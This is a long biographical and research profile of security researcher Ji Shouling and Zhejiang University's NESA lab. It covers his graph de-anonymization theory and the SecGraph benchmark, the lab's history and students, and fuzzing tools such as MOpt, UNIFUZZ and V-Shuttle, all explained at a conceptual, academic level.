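# Ji Shouling and the NESA security research group at Zhejiang University

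## Who is Ji Shouling, and what did he work on before Zhejiang University?

Ji Shouling, who publishes as Shouling Ji, is a computer security researcher at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, China. He directs the university's Network System Security and Privacy Research Lab (NESA), which looks for weaknesses in software, machine learning models and the ways organisations share data. His profile on the lab's website, Zhejiang University's *Shouling Ji*, lists him as Qiushi Distinguished Professor in the College of Computer Science and Technology, with an adjunct post at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in Atlanta. He holds two American doctorates, the first on radio networks and the second on identifying people in data from which their names had been removed. The second doctorate took him into security and privacy.

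### Two doctorates in Atlanta

Ji earned his bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science at Heilongjiang University in north-eastern China. He then moved to Georgia State University in Atlanta, where he finished a doctorate in computer science in August 2013, with Yingshu Li as his first advisor.

There he studied wireless sensor networks, in which small radio devices take measurements and relay them from device to device to one collecting station, the sink. The devices share the airwaves, so two that transmit too close together interfere with each other. In *Data Collection and Capacity Analysis in Large-scale Wireless Sensor Networks*, Ji (2013) asked how fast the sink can receive data despite this interference, and which transmission schedules reach that speed. He began with idealized networks, then studied networks whose links work only some of the time, and finally networks with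 no common clock or central controller. For the last kind, he proved that a decentralized schedule can collect data at a rate of the same order as a centrally coordinated one, whatever the size of the network.

*Continuous Data Collection Capacity of Wireless Sensor Networks Under Physical Interference Model*, a 2011 conference paper by Ji, Beyah and Li, is an example of this work. They divided the field into square cells and grouped the cells into larger blocks. Sensors at the same position in every block transmit at the same time, and the blocks are big enough that these transmitters do not interfere with one another. Readings travel from cell to cell towards the sink in one corner. The researchers proved that this schedule gathers one complete set of readings at a rate proportional to the channel's full bandwidth, which is the best order of growth possible. To collect many sets in succession,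 they compressed the data on the way and overlapped each round of collection with the next, which beat the previous best rate by a factor of at least √(n/log n) for n sensors.

Raheem Beyah, the paper's middle author, earned his doctorate at Georgia Tech and taught in Georgia State's computer science department before returning to Georgia Tech, according to Georgia Tech's *Raheem Beyah*. He leads its Communications Assurance and Performance Group (the CAP group), which works on network security. When the paper appeared in 2011, Beyah was already at Georgia Tech, while Ji and Li were at Georgia State. He and Ji had therefore been working together for at least about two years when Ji finished his first doctorate. Ji then earned a second in Beyah's field and school, electrical and computer engineering at Georgia Tech.

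Georgia Tech's repository dates that dissertation to 8 January 2016 and lists Matthieu Bloch as the advisor. Beyah was also involved in the work. He is the last author on the three main papers behind it, and the CAP group's web pages hosted the software. Ji's profile also lists an undated research internship at IBM's T. J. Watson Research Center. Two researchers from that centre, Mudhakar Srivatsa and Xin Hu, were among his co-authors in 2014 and 2015.

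### How graph de-anonymization works

Organisations share graph data with researchers and business partners. The data consist of nodes, which may be people, and the edges between them, which may be friendships, emails or phone calls. Before release, the owner usually removes the names but keeps the edges, which are what the recipient wants. Graph de-anonymization recovers the names. It works because a person's pattern of ties is often nearly unique, and much the same pattern appears wherever the same people interact.

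In a simple example, a phone company publishes which of six customers have called one another, replacing their names with the numbers 1 to 6. Customers 1, 2 and 3 have all called one another. Customer 4 has called 2 and 3, and also 5 and 6, who have had no other calls. An attacker then obtains a second graph that includes names, called the auxiliary graph, which in this example comes from friend lists copied from a social network. Ana, Ben and Carla are all friends with one another. Dev is friends with Ben and Carla, and also with Eve and Finn, who have no other friends.

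Suppose the attacker already knows that 1 is Ana and 2 is Ben. These known pairs are called seeds. Customer 3 is the only other customer who has calls with both 1 and 2, and Carla is the only other person who is friends with both Ana and Ben, so 3 is Carla. Customer 4 has calls with both 2 and 3, and Dev is the only person left who is friends with both Ben and Carla, so 4 is Dev. The attacker now has four names instead of two. Customers 5 and 6 each have calls only with 4, so the attacker can only guess which is Eve and which is Finn.

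Real graphs never match this neatly, because people who phone each other may not be friends online. A practical attack therefore scores how well each candidate fits and accepts a match only when the score is high enough. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov had already used Flickr to identify Twitter users in this way before Ji took up the subject. Srivatsa (later Ji's co-author) and Hicks had used Facebook to identify people in records of Wi-Fi contacts. Finding the seeds was the bottleneck, because Srivatsa and Hicks's methods had to try every possible assignment of them. The slowest method took 6.7 hours on a dataset of 125 users with five seeds.

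### Matching without seeds

In *Structural Data De-anonymization*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2014) removed the need for seeds by treating the attack as a search over complete matchings. To score a proposed matching, they used it to translate each anonymous node's neighbours into names, then counted the neighbours that appear in one graph but not in the other. The matching's error is the sum of these counts over all nodes, and the attacker's best guess is the matching with the least error.

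In the phone example, the true matching has an error of 0. Swapping Ana and Dev raises the error to 8, but swapping Ben and Carla leaves it at 0 because they occupy mirror-image positions and only the seed distinguished them. Eve and Finn are still interchangeable. When the graphs are noisy, even the true matching has some error. In Ji and colleagues' ten-node illustration, the true matching has an error of 20, and swapping two users raises it to 28.

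Even when both graphs are noisy, the correct matching should produce fewer disagreements than a wrong one. The model assumes that each graph is an incomplete copy of a true network, and that every real tie appears in each copy independently with probability q. If two people have a real tie with probability p, then under the correct matching the copies disagree about them only when exactly one copy includes the tie, which has probability 2pq(1 − q). A wrong matching compares two unrelated pairs. If those pairs are equally likely to have a tie, the probability of disagreement is 2pq(1 − pq). This is higher because p is less than 1, and the difference is large in a sparse network. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.8, the probability is about 0.016 per pair for a wrong match and 0.003 for a correct one. Over enough pairs, chance is very unlikely to reverse this difference.

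The actual theorem allows for people with very different numbers of ties. If l is the lowest tie probability of any pair in the network and h is the highest, the theorem requires that q > (h − l)/(h − hl), and that the gap between right and wrong matches be large enough relative to (ln n)/n, where n is the number of people. When both conditions hold, the probability that any wrong matching does as well as the true one goes to zero as the network grows. A parallel result covers attackers who tolerate mistakes on a fixed fraction of users.

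The condition on q is severe for real networks, in which a few people have thousands of ties and many have one or two. If h is 0.1 and l is 0.001, each graph must contain more than 99 per cent of the true ties. To assess actual data, Ji and colleagues replaced the two extremes with an average tie probability, estimated from the density of the graph, and then used the real spread of ties to work out how many nodes an attacker could identify. They did this for 26 datasets. The results are lower bounds calculated from a model, and nobody had to carry out an attack to get them. Six of the datasets show the range:

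| Dataset | Average ties per node | Nodes with five ties or fewer | Identifiable at q = 0.5 | At q = 0.8 | At q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orkut (social network) | 76.3 | 7.3% | 41.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Facebook (social network) | 43.7 | 11.3% | 39.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Google+ (social network) | 38.7 | 27.3% | 29.7% | 72.5% | 100% |
| Skitter (internet routing) | 13.1 | 55.4% | 16.2% | 41.2% | 59.1% |
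| Enron (email) | 10.7 | 67.9% | 17.9% | 44.5% | 63.4% |
| YouTube (social network) | 5.3 | 85.5% | 10.3% | 25.5% | 36.4% |

Google+ and Skitter have almost the same density, but at q = 0.95 the bound covers every Google+ user and only three fifths of Skitter's nodes. The difference comes from nodes with few ties, like Eve and Finn, whose share is twice as large in Skitter as in Google+.

The number of possible matchings grows from 720 for six people to more than two quintillion for twenty, so a practical attack based on the theorem can't check them all. Ji and colleagues' attack, Optimization-based De-Anonymization (ODA), instead matches nodes in batches, starting with the best-connected. It describes each node by its number of ties, its neighbours' numbers of ties, its distance from the biggest hubs and from nodes already matched, and its closeness to a random sample of the network. For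 each anonymous node, it keeps only the few most similar named candidates. It then searches for the combination of candidates with the least error, using a simplified measure based on differences in the number of ties, and never gives two nodes the same name. ODA keeps matches above a similarity threshold as reference points for the next batch and returns the remaining nodes to the pool. It stops when a round produces no acceptable match.

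ODA identified 86.9 to 95.5 per cent of 4.7 million Google+ users, and 77.7 to 83.3 per cent of about 200,000 users on Gowalla, a location-sharing network. The Google+ result is weaker evidence because the experimenters made both graphs by randomly deleting ties from the same original, which is exactly the kind of noise the theory assumes. The Gowalla test matched a graph built from users' check-ins against their friendships, which is closer to what an attacker would face. Both tests used the same set of people in each graph. *Blind De-anonymization Attacks using Social Networks* (2017) describes another seed-free attack, which uses machine learning and looks several steps out from each node, with results up to ten times better than those of existing attacks.

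In *On Your Social Network De-anonymizablity*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2015) brought seeds, the pairs an attacker already knows, back into the mathematics. They derived conditions for full and partial identification without assuming any particular distribution of ties, and applied them to 24 social networks. Of the four earlier analyses they discuss, two had left seeds out and two had counted only ties to seeds. One of the seed-based analyses also left out everyone with fewer than four ties, which in the YouTube data means 77 per cent of users. Ji and colleagues found that ties among people not yet identified are more useful to the attacker than ties to seeds, and that most of the networks were at least partly open to attack even without seeds.

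Ji's dissertation, *Evaluating the security of anonymized big graph/structural data*, combines these results with others, including an attack called De-SAG that uses people's attributes as well as their ties. It also gives formulas that relate how anonymous a graph is, how easily an attacker can undo that anonymity, and how much utility the graph keeps, meaning how well it still serves the purposes it was published for. Ji used these tools to evaluate more than 100 real datasets. Despite the change of subject, the mathematics resembles that of his first doctorate, since both rely on probabilistic bounds that hold as a network grows large.

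### SecGraph and its successors

Stripping out names is only the crudest form of anonymization, and researchers had proposed many stronger ones. Ji, Li and colleagues (2015), in *SecGraph*, put the leading methods and the leading attacks into one open-source program so that data owners and researchers could compare them on equal terms. They presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2015. (The group later built a comparable platform, DeepSec, for attacks on machine learning models.)

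SecGraph has three modules. The lab's software page, NESA's *SecGraph*, describes an anonymization module with 11 methods, which fall into five families:

- Edge editing adds and deletes ties at random, or switches them between nodes.
- Methods based on k-anonymity alter the graph until each node looks like at least k − 1 others, for instance by having the same number of ties.
- Clustering methods merge nodes into groups and publish facts about the groups.
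- Differential privacy adds calibrated noise to statistics of the graph and generates a new graph from them.
- The random-walk method replaces a tie to a neighbour with a tie to someone a few steps further away.

The utility module has 19 measures of how useful the anonymized graph still is. Twelve are graph utilities, such as the distribution of ties, the length of paths and the tendency of a person's friends to know one another. Seven are application utilities, which test whether the graph still supports practical tasks such as detecting communities, finding the most influential users or spotting fake accounts. The de-anonymization module has 15 attacks, some with seeds and some without. They include Ji's own ODA, under the name JLSB, and his adaptive attack for cases where the two graphs share only some of their people. A graph's owner can anonymize it, measure its utility, attack it,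 and then decide whether to publish it.

The conference slides by Ji and colleagues list two datasets for the experiments. The Enron email network has 36,700 users and about 200,000 edges, and a network of Facebook friendships in the New Orleans area has 63,700 users and 820,000 edges.

The anonymization methods preserved most graph utilities at least partly or under some conditions, but every method lost at least one application utility and was vulnerable to at least one attack. A method's vulnerability depended on how much utility it preserved and which kind, because attackers match graphs using the same structure that makes them useful. No attack was best in every case, since success varied with the two graphs' similarity, their density and the attack's rules of thumb. Ji and colleagues also gave some attacks false seeds, which made up 4 to 48 per cent of the total, and found that attacks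 using the structure of the whole graph were more robust than those using only a node's surroundings.

SecGraph could test a graph only by attacking it, and an attack that fails today does not show that the data are safe. In *Quantifying Graph Anonymity, Utility, and De-anonymity*, Ji, Du and colleagues (2018) extended the program into SecGraph+, which adds formulas like those Ji had derived in his dissertation. Data owners can use them to estimate how much anonymity remains at a given level of utility.

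Tang, Han and colleagues (2019), including Beyah and Ji, presented the next version, *ShareSafe*. They wrote that SecGraph's many algorithms and settings made it hard to use, that it offered no general measure of security, and that its experiments ignored how much the attacker's seeds and the shape of the graph affect the outcome. ShareSafe adds a module that scores a graph by the share of its nodes that stand out structurally. Another module recommends methods that provide the utility and protection the owner says the data need.

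Tang and colleagues tested it on a Facebook graph of 4,039 users and a graph of 5,881 Bitcoin traders. Narayanan and Shmatikov's attack did best on the Facebook graph, where it identified about 90 per cent of users once the auxiliary graph was similar enough, and worst on the Bitcoin graph, which supports SecGraph's finding that no attack is best in every case. The paper's introduction gives the gain from a few seeds as 40 per cent, and its results give more than 60 per cent for 30 seeds. The paper concludes that seeds help an attacker far more than a larger auxiliary graph does. This seems to conflict with the 2015 finding that structure matters more than seeds, but both can be true, because the earlier result concerns how much information the graph contains and the later one concerns how much of that information existing attacks use.

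## How was the NESA group founded, and how did it grow?

Ji probably moved from Atlanta to Hangzhou in 2016. His biography on the NESA Research Lab's website gives his current title, but not the year he arrived or his first post there. His second dissertation dates from January 2016. The first entry on the lab's news page, dated 22 July that year, announces that the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (ACM CCS) had accepted "SmartWalk", a paper on the security of social networks.

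That entry is the earliest dated trace of NESA, whose founding date is unknown. It is weak evidence that the lab existed in Hangzhou that July, because Ji could have done the work in Atlanta, and whoever built the page could have included older news. The first evidence of a physical lab is a visit by Zhiyun Qian of the University of California, Riverside, on 26 December 2016. NESA therefore existed by the end of 2016, and possibly by that summer.

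### A purpose brought from Atlanta

Ji holds an adjunct research position at Georgia Tech in Beyah's school, Electrical and Computer Engineering. He and Beyah continued to publish together, for instance on ShareSafe in 2019.

NESA's statement of purpose follows the CAP group's almost word for word. Georgia Tech's *Surviving Cyberspace* (2014) describes the CAP group's goal as developing algorithms that make networks safer and more efficient, and computers "more accountable and less vulnerable to attacks and abuse". The statement on the NESA Research Lab's home page ends with the same words. The CAP version appeared more than a year and a half before the first trace of NESA, so NESA almost certainly borrowed the wording from CAP.

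The differences are small. NESA promises "theories, techniques, and systems" instead of algorithms, which fits its director's background, since he proved theorems in both of his doctorates. A Georgia Tech profile of Beyah describes his research as combining networking and security, and NESA adds AI and data analytics to those fields. AI may have been added later, since most of the papers the lab announced in 2016 and 2017 were about networks, passwords, phones and graph data.

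The list of research topics on NESA's home page also leaves out the CAP group's main applications. Beyah told Georgia Tech that his group concentrated on the Internet of Things (everyday devices with a wireless connection, such as thermostats and toasters) and on computer-controlled physical systems such as power grids. NESA has published on both. In December 2017, for example, it announced a paper on recognising devices in computer-controlled systems by their physical behaviour, and since 2020 it has regularly published papers on flaws in Internet of Things devices.

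### Visitors who stayed in touch

Five researchers from American universities visited the lab in its first months. Qian came first, and Yue Chen of Florida State University and Ting Wang of Lehigh University followed a day apart in January 2017. Kangjie Lu of Georgia Tech visited in June, Wang returned in August, and Xuhong Zhang of the University of Central Florida visited in September. The news page lists no later visitors.

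Wang and Zhang later worked with the group. In June 2019 the lab congratulated Wang and a junior co-author on "Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire", which USENIX Security had accepted. Zhang's connection has lasted longest. The computer science bibliography dblp lists Zhang and Ji as co-authors of TextDefense, a paper on detecting manipulated text that the lab announced in March 2025, seven and a half years after the visit. Zhang may also have taken a job in Hangzhou. Zhenyuan Li, who joined Zhejiang University's School of Software Technology in June 2023, names Zhang as one of two close collaborators, though that doesn't establish who employs Zhang.

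### Students and their papers

The lab usually announces a paper by congratulating the student or colleague behind it, so its news page is a rough record of the group's emerging researchers. Xurong Li and Xiang Ling appear in July 2017, with two papers on weaknesses in the protocols browsers use to fetch web pages. Haiqin Weng and Tianyu Du follow in January 2018, with a study of online shopping fraud.

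Computer security has four top conferences: ACM CCS, USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). In 2018, NESA congratulated junior authors on papers at these conferences for the first time. In July it congratulated one on an ACM CCS paper, in September Ling and two others on DeepSec at IEEE S&P, and in November Jinfeng Li and Du on TextBugger, an NDSS paper on fooling text classifiers. Chenyang Lyu followed in May 2019 with a fuzzing paper at USENIX Security and had three more fuzzing papers accepted by the end of 2022.

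The announcements for the four conferences add up as follows:

| Year of announcement | Papers at the four conferences |
|---|---|
| 2016 (from July) | 1 |
| 2017 | 0 |
| 2018 | 3 |
| 2019 | 2 |
| 2020 | 6 |
| 2021 | 12 |
| 2022 | 6 |
| 2023 | 10 |
| 2024 | 9 |

Four more followed in the first three months of 2025. The increase came in 2020 and 2021, about when students who had joined in the first two years would have been well into their doctorates. The table overstates what the lab did alone, because it includes work led by outside partners such as Wang. The conferences also accepted many more papers in the 2020s than in 2018, so any active group would have seen part of this rise.

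Undergraduates also joined the group. Juntao Ji, who studied information security and graduated in 2020, was unsure whether research was for him and took his questions to two professors, Kui Ren and Shouling Ji, according to Zhejiang University's *JI Juntao* (2021). Shouling Ji gave him a place at NESA, where he helped Xurong Li with the lab's routine work while taking 30 to 38 credit hours of courses each semester.

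According to the university's article, he had his first journal paper as a sophomore. The lab announced a journal paper by the two students in September 2019, when a member of the class of 2020 would have been starting his fourth year, so the earlier date is probably when he did the research, not when the paper was accepted. He later turned down a job at Alibaba and stayed at the university for graduate school, but switched to AI-aided design.

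Another student, Ping He, won second prize in a national information security contest for undergraduates in 2021. Two years later the lab congratulated "Ping", presumably the same person, on an ACM CCS paper about getting malicious Android apps past machine learning detectors.

At NESA, Du worked on topics ranging from online fraud to proofs that a neural network will withstand small changes to its input. Du became a postdoctoral scholar at Pennsylvania State University in August 2022 and returned to Zhejiang University a year later as an assistant professor in the School of Software Technology.

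In the news page's only entry on thesis defences, from March 2024, the lab congratulated Chenghui on a doctorate, and Yangkai and Zeyu on master's degrees. Chenghui's name had first appeared in 2020, on a study of text CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to tell people from programs. Du must have finished well before March 2024, so the page doesn't list all the lab's graduates.

### How the lab is organised

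In April 2024, the NESA Research Lab's people page had headings for professors, associate professors, assistant professors, researchers, doctoral students, master's students, undergraduates, visiting students and alumni. Ji co-supervised some students with three other professors, listed only as He, Cheng and Chen.

The lab divides its research into four areas: data-driven security, AI and security, software and system security, and big data mining and analysis. In data-driven security, it studies online crime and fraud, medical data, passwords and CAPTCHAs. In AI and security, it studies attacks on machine learning models and the privacy of their training data. It also uses AI to find flaws in ordinary software, including through what it calls smart fuzzing. Its big data research includes social network analysis.

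The remaining list of topics, third on the home page, should cover software and system security according to its heading, but it consists of graph privacy, de-anonymization, differential privacy and web privacy. It looks left over from an older division that gave the subject of Ji's second doctorate its own area. If so, the lab changed the heading when its work on software grew but didn't update the list.

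### Ji's posts and honours

In February 2018 the Chinese government selected Ji for its National 1000 Young Talents Program, which aimed to bring young scientists with experience abroad into posts in China. He already had one government award, the 2012 prize for outstanding Chinese students who pay for their own studies overseas. In April 2018 the China Computer Federation, the country's main professional body for computer scientists, elected him to its technical committee on blockchain. He had joined its database committee in 2017.

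Security conferences abroad have asked Ji to help choose their papers, which shows his standing among researchers there. He served on the programme committees of smaller meetings in 2015 and 2016. ACM CCS invited him to join its committee in March 2018, followed by NDSS in April 2021 and USENIX Security in January 2024. In April 2023 he became an associate editor of *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*, one of the field's main journals, a role that involves sending submissions out for review and recommending which to accept.

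The date of Ji's promotion to Qiushi Distinguished Professor is uncertain, and the promotion isn't on the news page. The biography that gives the title also lists ten best or outstanding paper awards, including one from ACM CCS 2021, so that version dates from November 2021 or later. He may have held the title before then.

### The university around it

Zhejiang University was expanding its cybersecurity teaching and research in these years. It had started an undergraduate specialisation in information security in 2012, according to its *网络空间安全研究中心团队情况介绍表*, a 2025 profile of its cybersecurity research centre. In 2016 it was among the first universities in China to gain the right to award doctorates and master's degrees in cybersecurity as a separate discipline. It set up the research centre in 2017 and a cybersecurity school in 2019. The university's president at the time, Zhaohui Wu, chaired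 the group in charge of the effort, according to an earlier version of the profile.

Of the 35 members in the 2025 profile, eleven have biographies that give an arrival date, and ten of them arrived in 2018 or later. By 2018, NESA already had its first students and had published its first papers.

Ji is not among the 35. His post is in the College of Computer Science and Technology, and NESA appears to be a lab of that college that works with the centre but is not part of it. But Kui Ren, the other professor whom Juntao Ji consulted, both leads the research centre and is dean of the college. He is also dean of the new school, according to Zhejiang University's *School of Cyber Science and Technology*.

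NESA also works in all four of the centre's fields: data security and privacy, the security of hardware and software systems, AI security, and network security. Some people are involved in both groups. Between December 2020 and December 2021, NESA congratulated Zhenguang Liu, a member of the centre who studies AI and blockchain security, on four papers, including one on finding flaws in smart contracts, the programs that run on blockchains.

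The school soon became far bigger than any single lab. Zhejiang University's *浙江大学网络空间安全学院团队情况介绍表*, a profile of the school from 2023 or later, lists more than 40 academic staff, with 110 doctoral and 139 master's students on its site. The university also says it came first in the world in 2023 and second in 2024 on CSRankings, which ranks computer science departments by their papers at selected conferences. Those rankings were based on the previous three years' papers in computer security and mobile computing. CSRankings counts papers from all four leading security conferences, so NESA's papers there would have helped.

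In May 2026, the newest item on NESA's home page was dated 24 April 2025. It was about a way to check that data meant to be deleted from a machine learning model is really gone. The lack of later news is poor evidence that the group was inactive, because when the announcements stopped, it still had two papers to present at IEEE S&P in May 2025 and three at USENIX Security that August.

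## What did the group contribute to fuzzing?

Fuzzing automatically runs a program on many generated inputs to find those that make it fail. A crash often comes from a memory error that an attacker could exploit. NESA's early fuzzing papers covered how a fuzzer should alter its inputs and how to compare fuzzers. The group then built fuzzers for software that general-purpose ones test badly, such as virtual hardware and the programs that run WebAssembly code.

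### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

A coverage-guided fuzzer records which parts of the program each input reaches. AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), a widely used example, starts with a queue of valid files, such as ordinary pictures for an image viewer. It then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a file from the queue.
2. Mutate it, for instance by flipping a bit, adding a small number to a byte or deleting a few bytes.
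3. Run the program on the mutated file.
4. Report the file if the program crashes, and add it to the queue if it reaches new code.

The last step lets the fuzzer build on partial success. Suppose a program checks one letter at a time whether a file begins with B, U and G, and fails only if all three match. Guessing all three bytes at random would take about 16.8 million tries on average. A fuzzer that keeps every file that passes one more check needs about 256 tries per letter, or 768 in all, provided it is changing the right byte.

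### MOpt: choosing better mutations

AFL has a fixed set of mutation operators, the kinds of change it can make to a file. In its main random stage, called havoc, it chooses among them with equal probability. Lyu, Ji and colleagues (2019) showed in *MOPT* that this wastes effort because some operators are far more productive than others. When AFL tested the video converter avconv, flipping single bits produced 49 per cent of the interesting files, those that caused a new crash or took a new path through the program. Several other operators produced less than 2 per cent each. The best mix also depends on the program. Adding to or subtracting from single bytes produced 12 per cent of the interesting files for avconv, but 23 and 28 per cent for two image tools.

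These figures come from AFL's deterministic stage, which applies the operators to each new file in a fixed order. Single-bit flipping runs first, so it may lead partly because it makes the easy discoveries before the other operators run.

MOpt learns the probabilities while the fuzzer runs. It adapts particle swarm optimization, a search method in which many "particles" move towards the best positions found so far. In MOpt each particle is an operator, and its position is the probability of choosing that operator. After each round, MOpt updates every operator in two steps:

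v ← w·v + r·(L − x) + r·(G − x)

x ← x + v

Here x is the operator's current probability and v is how far it moves. L is the probability at which the operator was most efficient, measured as interesting files per use. G is the operator's share of all the interesting files found so far. The inertia weight w sets how much of the previous movement carries over, and r is a random number between 0 and 1.

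Suppose an operator has x = 0.10, v = 0.02, L = 0.20 and G = 0.16, with w and r both 0.5. The new v is 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.09, so x rises to 0.19. MOpt then keeps each operator's x within set limits and rescales all the values to add up to 1. If the other operators' values now total 0.76, the sum is 0.95, so the fuzzer will use this operator with probability 0.19/0.95 = 0.20, twice as often as before.

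A single set of probabilities could get stuck at a mediocre solution, so MOpt keeps several sets, called swarms. It tries each one briefly, uses the most productive for a longer run, then updates them all and starts again.

MOpt also limits the time AFL spends in its deterministic stage. On three of four programs, AFL spent more than 70 per cent of a 24-hour run in that stage, and on avconv it didn't finish the stage for even one file. MOpt's "pacemaker" mode skips the stage once the fuzzer has gone a set time without a discovery. Only one of MOpt's two versions later turns the stage back on.

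Lyu and colleagues ran both versions of MOpt and ordinary AFL for 240 hours on each of 13 open-source programs, including PDF, audio and image tools. AFL found 610 distinct crashes, and the two versions found 2,805 and 2,944. AFL found 33 vulnerabilities and the MOpt versions found 88 and 85, a smaller gain because many crashes can have the same cause. Together, the two versions found 112 vulnerabilities, of which 97 were new and 66 of those received numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

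One of the bugs was in pdfimages, which extracts pictures from PDF files. None of the starting files contained a picture in the CCITT fax format, but MOpt produced a damaged PDF that triggered the fax decoder and made it access memory beyond the end of an array.

The headline gain is not all due to the swarms. Lyu and colleagues tested the two changes separately on four programs and counted the distinct crashes after 240 hours:

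| Program | AFL | With swarms only | With pacemaker only | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pdfimages | 16 | 18 | 43 | 322 |
| w3m (text browser) | 0 | 74 | 44 | 138 |
| objdump (program inspector) | 5 | 77 | 170 | 239 |
| infotocap (terminal tool) | 86 | 97 | 436 | 687 |
| Total | 107 | 266 | 693 | 1,386 |

Skipping the slow stage helped more than the swarms did and required no learning. But the swarms doubled the total once the fuzzer was spending its time in the random stage, the only stage whose probabilities they control.

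The advantage also varied with the fuzzer and the test. VUzzer is a fuzzer with a different mutation strategy and no deterministic stage. Adding MOpt to it raised the number of crashes found from 12 to 16 on one program and from 54,500 to 56,109 on another, but made no difference on three of the seven programs. In a separate experiment with 30 repetitions, MOpt found more crashes than the fuzzers AFL, VUzzer and Angora in 11 of 13 settings, and in one of the other two, no fuzzer found anything.

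Researchers outside the group have adopted and criticised MOpt. AFL++, the community-maintained successor to AFL, incorporates it and includes its documentation as *Readme. Mopt*. *DARWIN* (2022), which presents a competing way to choose mutations, describes MOpt as the first approach to optimise the choice of operators, though Lyu and colleagues cite two earlier attempts that used reinforcement learning and say these brought little improvement in finding vulnerabilities. *DARWIN* also argues that tracking both a local and a global best makes the search complicated and computationally demanding. MOpt's own speed figures don't settle this. The version that can turn the deterministic stage back on ran more tests per second than AFL on average, but fewer on seven of the 13 programs, and skipping files that run slowly raised its average.

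### UNIFUZZ: testing the claims of superiority

Like most papers on new fuzzers, the MOpt paper reported that its tool beat other fuzzers. Such claims were hard to compare because researchers chose their own test programs, repeated experiments too few times, or copied other fuzzers' results from papers that had used different computers. In *UNIFUZZ*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2020) built a common platform for comparing fuzzers, similar to SecGraph for graph anonymization. They presented it at USENIX Security in 2021.

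The platform includes 35 fuzzers and 20 real programs. It measures the number and quality of the bugs each fuzzer finds, how quickly and consistently it finds them, its code coverage, and the computing resources it uses. While preparing the fuzzers, Li and colleagues found more than 15 serious flaws in them, including some in tools presented at leading conferences.

They then ran each of the eight fuzzers on each program 30 times, for 24 hours each time. No fuzzer was best on every program, which contradicted the impression given by the fuzzers' own papers. The ranking depends heavily on the measure, as the results for five of the eight show. A "rare" bug here is one that only one fuzzer found.

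| Fuzzer | Programs with significantly more bugs than AFL | Programs where it found the most bugs | Rare bugs | Rare bugs outside tcpdump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOpt | 17 | 3 | 90 | 86 |
| QSYM | 13 | 5 | 262 | 58 |
| Angora | 11 | 3 | 56 | 55 |
| Honggfuzz | 11 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| AFLFast | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

QSYM found 262 rare bugs, nearly three times as many as MOpt, but 204 of them were in tcpdump, a network tool. MOpt found the most rare bugs in the other programs.

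In UNIFUZZ's comparison, MOpt improved on AFL more consistently than any other fuzzer, though it was seldom the best choice for a particular program. The comparison wasn't independent, because five of MOpt's seven authors also worked on UNIFUZZ. The 2019 MOpt paper had counted 23 bugs for MOpt and two for AFL on md5sum, a program from the LAVA-M benchmark of artificial bugs. UNIFUZZ used different experimental settings and found no significant difference between the two fuzzers on that program.

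LAVA-M was a poor guide to how fuzzers perform on real software in general. VUzzer64, a version of VUzzer, beat AFL on all four LAVA-M programs but on at most one of the 19 real programs it could run. Code coverage was also an imperfect substitute for counting bugs. On most programs, the correlation between coverage and the number of bugs found was below 0.6.

The number of bugs counted depended on the tools used to check the crashes. Li and colleagues collected 329,857 crash files and examined them with two standard tools, AddressSanitizer and GDB. Both tools confirmed 61.1 per cent of the crashes, only one confirmed 26.7 per cent, and neither confirmed 12.2 per cent. On the video program ffmpeg, only Honggfuzz found bugs according to AddressSanitizer, but GDB also showed bugs found by AFL and AFLFast.

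### V-Shuttle: fuzzing virtual hardware

A hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one computer and keeps them apart. It gives each machine imitation hardware, such as a disk, a network card and a USB controller. A flaw in one of these virtual devices can let an attacker who controls a virtual machine escape into the host computer.

*V-SHUTTLE* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) presents a fuzzer for such devices. They are difficult to fuzz because many use direct memory access (DMA), in which the virtual machine leaves data in its own memory and gives the device an address, and the device fetches the data itself. In QEMU, an open-source hypervisor, 72.5 per cent of devices in the five most popular categories use DMA.

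The data often contain further addresses. One of QEMU's USB controllers, for example, reads a link to a descriptor of the next transfer, which contains the address of the data to transfer and a link to another descriptor. An ordinary fuzzer fills these fields with random bytes, so the links almost never lead to a valid structure, and the device stops before running most of its code. An earlier hypervisor fuzzer, Nyx, could build valid structures, but only after an expert had written the rules for them.

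When the device tries to read the bytes at some address, V-Shuttle intercepts the read, ignores the address, and supplies the next bytes of the fuzzer's input. Every link therefore leads to usable data, and the fuzzer only has to produce a flat sequence of pieces rather than a tree.

This creates a smaller problem, because the second piece may be a transfer descriptor in one run and another kind of structure in the next, so bytes that worked well for one end up in the other. V-Shuttle therefore analyses the hypervisor's source code beforehand, labels the structures that each read fills, and keeps a separate queue of inputs for each label. In tests on three USB controllers, adding the labels let the fuzzer reach more code.

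Pan and colleagues' fuzzer found 35 new vulnerabilities in QEMU and VirtualBox, another widely used hypervisor, and 17 of them received CVE numbers. The 35 included integer overflows and cases where a device used memory it had already released or accessed memory outside the bounds of its data. The fuzzer covered more code than three earlier hypervisor fuzzers, including Nyx. Adapting it to a new hypervisor took about an hour, and the researchers moved it to a commercial platform at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group.

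The paper won the Best Paper Award at ACM CCS in November 2021. Xuhong Zhang, who had visited the lab four years earlier, co-wrote it.

V-Shuttle needs the hypervisor's source code, so it can't test closed-source products. It also reaches only code that the devices use. *NecoFuzz* (2025) points out that V-Shuttle and similar fuzzers miss the part of a hypervisor that lets one virtual machine run inside another, because that part responds to special processor instructions rather than device requests.

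### Firmware, kernels and WebAssembly

The group continued to work on general methods. Lyu followed MOpt with EMS, which uses the history of earlier mutations to choose new ones, and SLIME, which sets how much effort to spend on each input. But much of the later work, according to announcements by the NESA Research Lab, adapted fuzzing to particular kinds of software. In 2021 the lab announced iFIZZ, which tests how firmware in Internet of Things devices handles faults. SyzTrust, for the small protected operating systems on such devices, and MOCK, for operating system kernels, followed in the summer of 2023. FirmRCA, accepted in 2024, traces firmware crashes found by fuzzing back to their causes. The lab has also built fuzzers for browsers and web services.

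Some of the group's other work finds bugs by analysing code without feeding it generated inputs. One project compares similar paths through a program to find missing security checks.
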